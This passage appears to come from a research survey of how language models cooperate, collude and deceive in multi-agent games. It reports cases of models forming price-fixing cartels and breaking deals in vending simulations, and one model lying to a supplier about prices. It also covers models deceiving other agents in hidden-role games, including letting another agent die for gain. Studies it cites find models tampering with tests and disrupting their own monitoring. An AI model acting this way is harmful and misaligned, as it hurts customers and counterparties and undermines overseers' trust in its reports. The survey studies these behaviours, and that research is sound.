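The team also made punishment anonymous, so that a punished agent learned only that it had lost tokens. False promises then rose from 0% to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok. These increases are too small to support Seyedin and colleagues' interpretation that honesty depends on accountability. Each condition had at most five runs, and results varied widely between batches with nominally the same settings. When agents couldn't communicate and had no manager, Gemini contributed 96% of the time in one batch and 55.5% in another, while DeepSeek went from 64% to 97%. The salary result is also uncertain because the figures for unpaid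 managers come from a different batch.

### A prompt about winning

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a war game that shows how easily wording and scoring get mixed together. Two models fight on a small map, and each sees only part of it. A model can win by destroying the enemy's base with tanks, by launching a nuclear bomb in a turn when the enemy doesn't, or by getting the enemy to accept an ultimatum. Fifteen models played 54 matches, of which 46 (85%) ended in a nuclear victory. The share was 78% in the 36 matches played under the later, more consistent rules.

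The prompt's opening sentence names the nuclear and military routes to victory, and the prompt mentions peace only as a way to force a draw. Ricci accepts that this wording plausibly affected the results but never tested another. It might help explain why the models accepted only one of 14 peace offers, but it can't easily explain why they preferred bombs to tanks, since the prompt names both. The prompt used in these matches also included advice to push tanks into enemy territory, yet only four matches ended in a conquest by tanks.

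The scoring could explain the refusals even if the wording had no effect. A win earns 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat 0, so a model trying to maximize its points should accept peace only if its chance of winning is below one third. Both players' chances can be that low only if mutual destruction is quite likely, and it never happened. At least one side therefore had a reason to keep fighting at almost any moment.

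The rules probably influenced the choice of weapon. In the earlier versions, tanks had to hit a base four times to destroy it, and all 18 matches ended with a bomb. Later versions required only two hits, and tanks won 4 of 36 matches. Other rules changed at the same time, so this is weak evidence too.

The nuclear launches are weak evidence about betrayal, because the object of the game is to destroy the other side and the models accepted only three of 46 proposed ceasefires, so they had few agreements to break. In the one accepted peace offer, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb and would launch unless GLM agreed to a draw. According to Ricci, DeepSeek had 24. GLM had only 11 and accepted. DeepSeek exaggerated to make peace when it was probably about to win.

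### Payoffs, wording or model?

Few of these comparisons change only one thing. Within any one game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, only the model and its assigned promise differ meaningfully, and the model accounts for gaps of up to 83 percentage points. The three goals given to Kimi-K2 and the permission to lie given to GPT-5-mini change only the wording. The comparison involving the manager's salary comes closest to changing only the payoffs, but it measures vote trading rather than broken promises.

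These effects depend on one another, so we can't assign each cause a separate share. Moving from the Volunteer's Dilemma to Public Goods raised Qwen3-235B's rate of broken promises from 0% to 83% and lowered Qwen3-30B's from 17% to 0%. Averaging over models would hide both changes.

A better test of payoffs would keep the same story and change only one number. In a three-player Public Goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, each token a player contributes returns half a token to that player, so the player gains by breaking a promise to contribute. With a multiplier of 4, the same token returns 1.33, so the player gains by keeping the promise. A model that broke such promises only at the lower multiplier would be responding to the payoffs. If it broke them at both, the cause would have to be the wording or the model itself.

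## When does cooperation become collusion?

A player who keeps a promise to contribute in Public Goods helps everyone in the game. Two shops that keep a promise to hold prices high help each other, but their customers pay more. If the score leaves out the customers, keeping either promise looks like successful cooperation.

### A definition based on payoffs

Jack Foxabbott and colleagues proposed a definition of collusion in 2023 that compares what each party gets with and without the coordination. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, write it as a pair of inequalities. Let *C* be a group of agents, *π* the way everybody would otherwise play, and *π*′ the way they play when the group coordinates. The group colludes if

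*U<sub>j</sub>*(*π*′) > *U<sub>j</sub>*(*π*) for the agents *j* in *C*, and *U<sub>i</sub>*(*π*′) < *U<sub>i</sub>*(*π*) for the agents *i* outside it,

where *U* is an agent's expected payoff. The members gain and the outsiders lose. The definition requires neither secrecy nor intent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) gives Foxabbott's reasons: the harm occurs either way, and the team did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

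A market with two sellers shows how this works. It uses the demand formula of Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Each seller pays $1 to make a unit. If they charge *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the first seller sells

*q*<sub>1</sub> = 100 × e<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> / (e<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + e<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)</sup> + 1).

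The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing. Buyers' surplus is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay. Here it equals 25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator. The table compares the competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price, with the price that maximises their joint profit.

| | Competitive price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|
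| Price | $1.47 | $1.92 |
| Units sold | 94 | 73 |
| Sellers' joint profit | $44.6 | $67.5 |
| Buyers' surplus | $71.5 | $32.7 |
| Total | $116.1 | $100.2 |

Moving from the first column to the second raises the sellers' profit by $22.9 and costs the buyers $38.8, so it is collusion by this definition. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each earns $33.7 at the high price, but a seller that cuts its price to $1.66 while the other keeps the high price earns $41.2. If competition then returns for good, each earns $22.3 a period. The formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma gives (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), so the threat of a price war can sustain the high price if *d* is at least about 0.4. An evaluator who counted only the sellers' points would credit them with solving a social dilemma.

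The definition depends on the choice of *π*. If the comparison starts from a price that is already high, a cartel that keeps its price there doesn't count as colluding. The definition is also too broad, because under zero-sum scoring it would count every successful alliance in Diplomacy as collusion, even though alliances are central to the game. A designer still has to decide which outsiders deserve protection. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion* points out that the definition also assumes we know each agent's incentives exactly.

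### Sellers that learn to keep prices up

The market in the example comes from a 2020 experiment by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which the sellers chose prices by Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *p*), of the long-run profit from charging price *p* in situation *s*, such as after a particular pair of prices in the previous period. After each period it replaces the estimate with

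(1 − *η*) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *η* (profit + *d* × the highest *Q* in the new situation),

where *η* sets how fast it learns. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. The only reward is the seller's own profit, and the formula has no term for the rival's profit or for an agreement.

With enough time to learn, these sellers settled on prices above the competitive level. According to Fish and colleagues, the sellers' strategies resembled a system of rewards and punishments. When one seller cut its price, the other cut its own for several periods, by a smaller amount each time.

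Economists disagree about whether such results are true collusion or a failure to learn. In true collusion, a seller keeps its price high because a price war would cost it more than a price cut would gain. But a Q-learner might also keep its price high because it stopped experimenting before discovering that a lower one earns more. The punishments that Calvano's team observed favour the first explanation, but other findings favour the second. Fish and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Asker and colleagues, in which telling Q-learners that demand falls as the price rises substantially changed the outcome. They also note that competitors can easily exploit Q-learners, although effective threats of punishment should prevent this.

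*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* casts doubt on algorithmic collusion. Most of the learning algorithms it tests reached competitive prices. Prices stayed high only when all the sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, and this effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew. But the paper mainly concerns bandit algorithms, which in their basic form estimate how profitable each price is without tracking the rival's last price. A seller using such an algorithm can't punish a rival for undercutting it, so the result is weak evidence about sellers that can.

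The buyers in the example lose $38.8 under either explanation, and both count as collusion by the payoff definition. The distinction still matters because better learning would correct a failure to learn but might make threats more dependable.

### Language models that fear price wars

Fish and colleagues put two copies of the language model GPT-4 in the same market, where each set one seller's price for 300 periods. Before each decision, a model saw up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes to itself. The models could not exchange messages, and nobody told them the demand formula or that the competitor was a machine. The researchers prompted them to seek the highest long-run profit and did not suggest coordinating.

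The team compared two endings for the prompt's opening paragraph, both encouraging the model to explore different prices. In the first, they repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability. In the second, they allowed "possibly risky or aggressive options" and added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each ending, prices stayed above the competitive level, but the first ending led to much higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would choose, and to profits close to the maximum. The hint about selling more probably did not cause the difference, because models given the first ending answered correctly when asked about this effect.

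The models may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected behaviour, the team reset the runs to an early period and replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices than it had originally. Such a warning can therefore cause high prices, but it is less clear how much this contributed in ordinary runs, because the models rarely wrote about price wars.

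The August 2026 version of the study reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, as well as with unequal demand and with sellers that use different pricing agents. Language models can also collude by means other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by models with a lasting memory divided a market by specialising in different goods, again without exchanging messages. It also cites work in which a platform and its sellers, without any agreement, separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

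### Vending machines on the same street

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its prompt makes the final bank balance the only measure of success. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can talk, trade or work together, but Andon Labs scores each one individually. The simulation includes customers and suppliers, but the score doesn't measure what happens to them.

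Futurism reported an early case of price-fixing, in which Anthropic's Claude formed a cartel and raised the price of bottled water to $3. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to initiate price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

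In a match that summer between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Sol broke a price-fixing deal that it had proposed. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol suggested that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14 to undercut them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that the models wrote to each other under pseudonyms. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors.

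An individual score rewards both the offer and the breach, as in the two-seller example. Customers would have been worse off if Sol had been honest with its rivals. A benchmark that gave points for keeping promises between agents would have marked Sol down for the breach, the one move that helped customers, though only by a cent.

The latest results show less collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 did not collude either. The objective had not changed, so the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 probably comes from the model. Opus 5.5 played only four games and faced different competitors, but its repeated refusals show that it had opportunities to collude.

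All three new models still deceived suppliers. In a solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these cases are unlikely to be memory errors.

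### Who accepts an unfair advantage?

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed their own deals. Zeng and Rudzicz used two four-player games to test whether models would take an unfair joint advantage that someone else offered them. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about the cards they put down, and whoever loses a challenge risks elimination. The other game was a text version of Cleanup, the orchard-cleaning game.

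One agent could accept or decline a tool, either a private channel or exclusive strategic advice, to share with a partner of its choice. The standard wording described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The partner could also refuse, and neither agent faced a stated penalty for refusing. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The table shows how acceptance changed with the wording for five of the larger models. Each cell gives the figure for the channel, then the figure for the advice.

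| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns raised | Unfair, with no instruction to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% | 68%, 24% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

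The last column is the closest to a test of the score's effect. The rules and points stayed the same, but the prompt no longer told the agents to maximise survival and points. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 became much less willing to take the advice, while Gemini and the open-weight models other than DeepSeek-R1 behaved as before. So the stated objective matters for some models, but most took the advice without it.

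Whether the models refused depended on how the offer was described. Both models that rejected the unfair offer often accepted the same capability when neutral wording left out the adversarial language and any mention of unfairness. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Removing only the unfairness label had less effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused both tools, while Qwen2.5-72B refused the channel but accepted the advice 86% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also refused two tools that were openly available to every player, so unfairness may not have been the reason for its original refusals, though it cited fairness when asked to explain them.

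The high acceptance rates may overstate the models' willingness to cheat, because the game's designer offered the channel and a player could reasonably treat it as part of the game. When the prompt no longer attributed the channel to the designer, GPT-4.1 accepted it 52% of the time, down from 100%, and a small Qwen model never accepted it. Most of the other models still did.

The tools did harm the players left out. Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small open-weight models. With the channel, colluders in Liar's Bar rose from about 10 points a game to 32. In Cleanup, the outsiders' scores mostly stopped growing, and an index of equality, where 1 means equal rewards, fell from 0.94 to 0.67 with the channel and to 0.79 with the advice. The advice in Liar's Bar told the partners how to favour each other, so its effect there shows that they followed instructions more than that they devised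 a strategy, whereas with the channel they worked out the favours themselves.

### When one team enters many players

Agents can also collude to manipulate the score itself, as in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament that marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 of the 223 programs. These programs recognised one another by their opening moves, after which most cooperated steadily while a favoured few defected against them. The favoured programs took the top three places, and many of the helpers finished near the bottom.

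In each round, a helper gives up 3 points so that the program it favours can gain 2. The sacrifice is worthwhile because the organisers ranked every entry separately. Over 200 rounds, the favoured program earns 1,000 points against a helper instead of 600. With 59 helpers among its 222 opponents, even earning only 600 against each of the others would give it an average of about 706 points a match, which an honest program can't reach by cooperating.

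The payoff definition misses this case if we treat each program as a player, because the helpers lose. It fits if we treat the team as the player, since the team cared only about its best result. Scoring the team on the average of its entries would have removed the incentive, because a pair averages 2.5 points a round when one program sacrifices itself for the other and 3 when both cooperate. The same problem arises when a company runs many copies of one model in a contest that ranks the copies individually. Team scoring works only if the organisers know which entries belong together, and a team that wants to win this way has reason to enter under several names.

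### Putting the outsiders in the score

In the two-seller market, a designer could add the buyers' surplus to the sellers' scores. Suppose each seller scores its own profit plus *v* times half the surplus, so the pair's combined score is their joint profit plus *v* times the whole surplus. Once *v* is above 22.9/38.8, or 0.59, the pair scores higher at the competitive price of $1.47 than at $1.92, but they could score higher still by agreeing on a price in between. The price that maximizes their combined score falls to $1.47 only when *v* reaches about 0.89. At *v* = 1 it falls to $1, the cost of production, which would leave a real firm no profit to cover fixed costs such as rent.

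The designer also has to choose whose losses count. Competition hurts outsiders, since a shop that cuts its prices takes business from the shop next door. If the score counted rival sellers' losses as fully as buyers' losses, it would discourage the price cuts that make competition useful. Relative scoring avoids this choice and still discourages cartels, but it rewards an agent for hurting its rivals even when the agent gains nothing else by it.

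*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts human anti-cartel methods for AI agents. These methods let a designer keep a simple profit score, but someone has to detect the collusion. That is hard when the sellers never exchange messages and their instructions contain nothing improper, as in Fish and colleagues' market.

The other drawback is that buyers' surplus is hard to measure outside a simulation. A simulator can calculate it because its programmers wrote the demand formula, but a real company doesn't know what each customer would have been willing to pay. The company could score an agent on prices instead, but the agent could then keep prices low and take money from customers some other way. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 paid out just $8.54 in customer refunds across six Arena runs.

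## Does lying in a game predict lying elsewhere?

A vending agent that invents a supplier's price breaks an ordinary rule of honest business, but hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us allow lying, and some players can hardly win without it. In these games, a few players secretly belong to an evil team and usually know who their teammates are. The rest are on a good team and don't know whom to trust. The players talk and then vote, often on whom to remove. Good players try to find the evil ones, who try to stay hidden.

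Frequent wins as an evil player don't prove that a model is a skilled liar, since the wins may come from other skills. And a model that lies because its role requires it may be honest when nothing requires it to lie.

### What a winning record shows

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes Clocktower Bench, which uses the game Blood on the Clocktower. Each day the players vote to execute somebody, and each night the leading evil player, the Demon, kills somebody. Patel ran 386 games, each with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on the Elo scale used in chess. A gap of that size means winning about 92% of games.

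In one game, Astra's evil team sacrificed a member. The Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power would still help the team after its death suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good players, all copies of Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate, and one of them used a real power to confirm that it had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and its team won.

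This is clearly planned, coordinated deception. The 430-point gap is harder to interpret, because models play on both sides and a good team wins by catching liars.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured skill at deceiving and skill at detecting impostors separately over more than 8,700 games of Among Us. In this game, impostors secretly kill crewmates, who try to finish their tasks or vote the impostors out. At fixed points in each discussion, agents reported what they believed about the others, which showed whether an impostor's words had changed anyone's mind. Models' ratings as crewmates correlated strongly with their skill at detecting impostors (0.81). Their ratings as impostors correlated only weakly with their skill at deceiving (0.22) and more strongly with survival (0.47). When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative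 scores for deception, so the impostors that won must have relied on something else.

Outright lies were also rare in the 1,100 games studied in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026). Impostors played by Meta's Llama 3.2 mostly gave vague or hedged answers. They deceived more under suspicion, but this did not reliably help them win.

Impostors still seem to need some deception to win, even if being better at it than other models adds little. *Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering impostors toward honesty cut their win rate from 51% to 5% with one method and 20% with another.

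So Long Sucker also makes betrayal necessary. John Nash and three other game theorists designed it in 1950. It has four players and only one can win, so every alliance has to end. In January 2026, a developer ran 162 games with four models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of the short games and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. In the longest games, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS won 10%. Gemini often offered to look after other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then kept them.

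The developer concluded that simple tests underestimate how well a model can deceive. But longer games also require players to keep track of more chips, and someone who played against the models reported that Kimi K2 kept getting confused about who had which ones. The 16 games among four copies of Gemini are more informative. The rules and the prize were the same, but the bank never appeared and the copies agreed to take turns instead. So a model's lies in a game don't predict its lies even in the same game against other opponents.

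### When a model can choose

Most hidden-role games assign the evil role, so a model that lies is partly following instructions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when a task gives a model a goal that requires deception, success shows that the model can deceive but not that it formed a deceptive aim of its own. Such tests may also fail to distinguish between models. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), which uses a game like Secret Hitler, all 38 models lied at least once.

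In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five players secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect at the start of each mission. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and exposing defectors, while defectors earn a bonus for sabotaging it without getting caught. The researchers set the points so that a careful lone defector could expect to earn more than a cooperator, but at greater risk.

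The same game then appeared in ten stories. In the default version, the players are on a fantasy quest. In others, they run a hospital where defectors secretly favour some patients, or an insurance company where defectors deny claims for profit. The table shows how often five of the twelve models chose to cooperate.

| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Hospital | Insurance | All ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
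| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 79% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 15% | 36% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 29% | 23% | 20% |

Olson and colleagues borrow the idea of a "magic circle" from writing on game design. Inside the circle, players set aside the usual social rules, so a model that recognises a game may behave in ways it wouldn't elsewhere. Claude and Qwen2.5 fit this account, since both defected more in the fantasy setting than in the hospital setting, but Gemma defected more in the hospital setting.

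Across all twelve models, the cooperation rate in the fantasy story correlates at only about 0.35 with the average rate in the other nine stories. Without Gemini, which defected in every story, the correlation is slightly negative. So a model's choices in the fantasy, the most game-like version, don't reliably predict its choices in the others. All ten versions still give the model rules and points, so even the hospital story doesn't show how a model would treat real patients.

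Willingness to defect also did not match skill at it, since Claude rarely chose to defect but was the most successful defector when it did. Multiplying every reward by ten made little difference to most of the open models tested, but some responded when only the reward for catching a defector rose.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) removes the deceptive role. Four agents each choose one of four rooms, three with food and one that is deadly. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the deadly room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone knows.

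If all the agents avoid the deadly room, two of them have to share a room, and the best possible scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1. If one agent enters it and the others spread out, the scores are 2, 2, 2 and −1. The informed agent can raise its own expected score from 1.5 to 2 by letting another agent die, but the total falls from 6 to 5. An agent scored on the total would have a reason to warn the others.

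Across eight models, the informed agent deceived the others in 73% of runs. The rate was 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, 90% for one GPT-5.6 model, and 6% for another, GPT-5.6 Terra. Casey and colleagues count silence as deception, which raises these figures. But Opus 5 proposed the deadly room to another agent in 90% of its runs, and Fable 5 in 82%.

When the prompt told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed only one model's behaviour. The models may have treated the deaths as part of a game, but this result alone isn't enough to show that.

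### Training a model to play

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained small open models on hidden-role games. They first gave the trained player 1 point if its side won and nothing otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but finished near 0.38. A win depends on what every player said and did, so it is hard to tell from this reward which of the model's own messages helped.

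Avalon's Assassin was an exception. This evil player can win at the end of the game by identifying a good player called Merlin. Rewarding wins alone produced steady improvement because the outcome depends so heavily on that guess.

The researchers then rewarded specific skills. When they rewarded correct guesses about who was on which team in Avalon, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. Three other models improved by 0.06 to 0.11. In Werewolf, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at finding the wolves rose from 0.46 to 0.65.

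Influencing other players was harder to learn. In a short version of Werewolf, models were trained to play the Minion, who helps the hidden werewolf by getting others to vote for somebody else. Votes for the Minion's chosen target rose by 28.7% for one DeepSeek model but only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. Gains were more even across models in Avalon, where they were rewarded for getting the group to approve or reject a proposed team.

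Combining the two kinds of reward worked best. When Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on the good side in six-player Werewolf this way, the side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. A good side trained on the nine-player version also won 72% to 96% of its games against models it had not trained with. These players mainly needed to find liars, so their success doesn't show that the training produced better liars.

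The Minion's training comes closest to teaching deception, because its reward rises when innocent players get the blame. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion can make a model more influential without making it more truthful, but they did not test the trained models' honesty outside the games.

### Would the lying spread?

No published study appears to have trained a model on a game that rewards lying and compared its honesty in ordinary tasks before and after, so the available evidence is indirect.

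Some older agents can't deceive anyone outside their game. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes one that chooses moves in a hidden-role game by calculating how each would change the other team's beliefs about its role. It needs a fixed set of players, roles and moves to do this. A language model doesn't, so it could also deceive people outside a game.

Skills that language models learn in games can carry over to other tasks. *Stratagem* (2026) reports that training on several games improved results on competition mathematics more than training on one. Ying and colleagues found that bidding strategies also carried over to new scenarios, but those scenarios were competitive too, and the test measured how often bidders won contracts.

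Models may nevertheless keep game lies separate from other lies. Everyone in Werewolf knows that some players have to deceive, so a false claim there doesn't betray the trust a user places in an assistant. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is deceiving strategically or just following an instruction. They do count a poker bluff as tactical deception, because the player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A bluff can therefore be real deception and still reveal little about the player's honesty outside the game.

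On the other hand, training may strengthen a general readiness to deceive, because nothing in the reward teaches the model to deceive only in the game. Narrow training has had broad effects in other cases. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that mixing as little as 1% of misaligned examples into ordinary training data made models dishonest elsewhere. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless cheating. The models then cheated in new ways, and some gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

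The best-known evidence for such spread comes from a November 2025 study of reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In reward hacking, a model gets its reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that learned to do this in Anthropic's own coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

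Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. The models reliably learned to hack, but their misbehaviour beyond hacking was inconsistent. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test but disrupted its own monitoring in only 4% of runs of another.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found even less spread to other misbehaviour. Unlike the other two teams, they never told their models that the hacks existed. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack rewards frequently, including in some new environments, but their scores on Anthropic's tests of broader misbehaviour stayed at about zero. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition, but acknowledge that their training may have been too weak to produce one.

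Reward hacking also differs from lying in Werewolf, because a model that hacks its reward is doing something its developers don't want. Experiments with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour, suggest that this difference matters. According to Anthropic, a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues showed that such a prompt can stop the behaviour from leading to broader misalignment. A prompt that tells a model to deceive the villagers may have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

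If permission to lie does limit the spread of lying beyond the game, hidden-role games may be less worrying than negotiation. The Qwen agent in Piche and colleagues' bargaining game learned to misstate the rules though it had no permission to lie, so its training was closer to reward hacking than to Werewolf, where lying is allowed.

### Does honesty carry over?

The evidence that honesty can spread is more direct. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in a simulated investment firm. The agents learned privately of a coming merger, decided whether to trade on it, reported their reasons to a manager and then answered the manager's questions. No prompt told them to use the information or hide it. Teams of three agents made the illegal trade in 68% of runs, compared with 35% for single agents.

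The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, such as admitting an earlier lie, none of which involved trading. Afterward, teams traded illegally in 37% of runs, down from 68%, and kept lying under questioning in 30%, down from 62%. Among the teams that traded illegally, the share that kept lying fell only from about nine in ten to about eight in ten, so the training reduced lying mostly by preventing the trades.

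In a later stage, a smaller model trained for honesty guided the larger model's answers word by word. This cut persistent lying from 80% to 3% in runs that combined a threat to the firm's survival with instructions to act ethically.

Casey and colleagues found a similar effect in *Four Bridges*, using two methods that other researchers had developed for different settings. With Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent, steering the model toward honesty reduced deception to 0%, and training it to stay honest under pressure reduced deception to 6%.

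Training in honesty can therefore carry over to situations that the training never covered. Training in lying may not carry over as well, because the honesty examples taught a rule meant to apply everywhere, while a Werewolf player learns to lie in one role.

Studies of lie detection give mixed evidence. The sandbox study *Among Us* (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise dishonesty from a model's internal activity, using examples where the model was told to pretend to be dishonest. The classifiers also flagged lies in the game, so the two kinds of lie seem to have something in common. But the model was playing a role in both, so this doesn't connect game lies with lies told outside a role. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to detect lies told by other models. In unfamiliar settings, these detectors barely did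 better than models that were only prompted to detect lies.

A single model can behave inconsistently, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. In Clocktower Bench, it helped its evil team by turning the village against an innocent player. As a vending agent, it refused to join cartels but lied to a supplier, so its refusal to collude didn't predict honesty even in the same role.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also found that most standard safety tests did not predict which models would learn harmful behaviour during reinforcement learning. Only scores for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, helped predict this, and only where the harmful behaviour was itself close to sycophancy.

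## How should tests of cooperation and honesty be scored?

Whether a vending agent like Claude Opus 5.5 counts as honest depends on which behaviour an evaluator measures. The evaluator's grade is also a scoring rule. Developers tend to release the agents that rank highest and train the next ones to rank higher, so a flawed ranking can lead to flawed agents.

### Testing agents among strangers

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, scores trained agents on how well they get on with players they have never met. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car maker that can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Some tests therefore place a few of the tested agents among a majority of strangers ("visitor mode"), and others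 place a few strangers among a majority of tested agents ("resident mode"). A third kind fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved like it. Developers can train their agents in the game for as long as they like, but not with the strangers.

The main score is the average return of the tested agents. If *m* of the players are tested agents and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the expected total reward of agent *i*, the score is

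(*R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub> + … + *R<sub>m</sub>*)/*m*.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios, scores the tested agents on their own average reward and leaves out the rewards of the strangers they play with. If the tested agents earn 10 points each, they score 10 whatever the strangers earn. Agapiou and colleagues argue that the total reward for all players can't serve as the score for the whole suite because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. They suggest measuring the strangers' returns separately, as a sign of how the agents might affect people.

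To compare scenarios, some researchers rescale the returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained on the test scenario. The rescaled scores can be misleading. In a game called Coins, random play did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate.

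### How contestants beat the test

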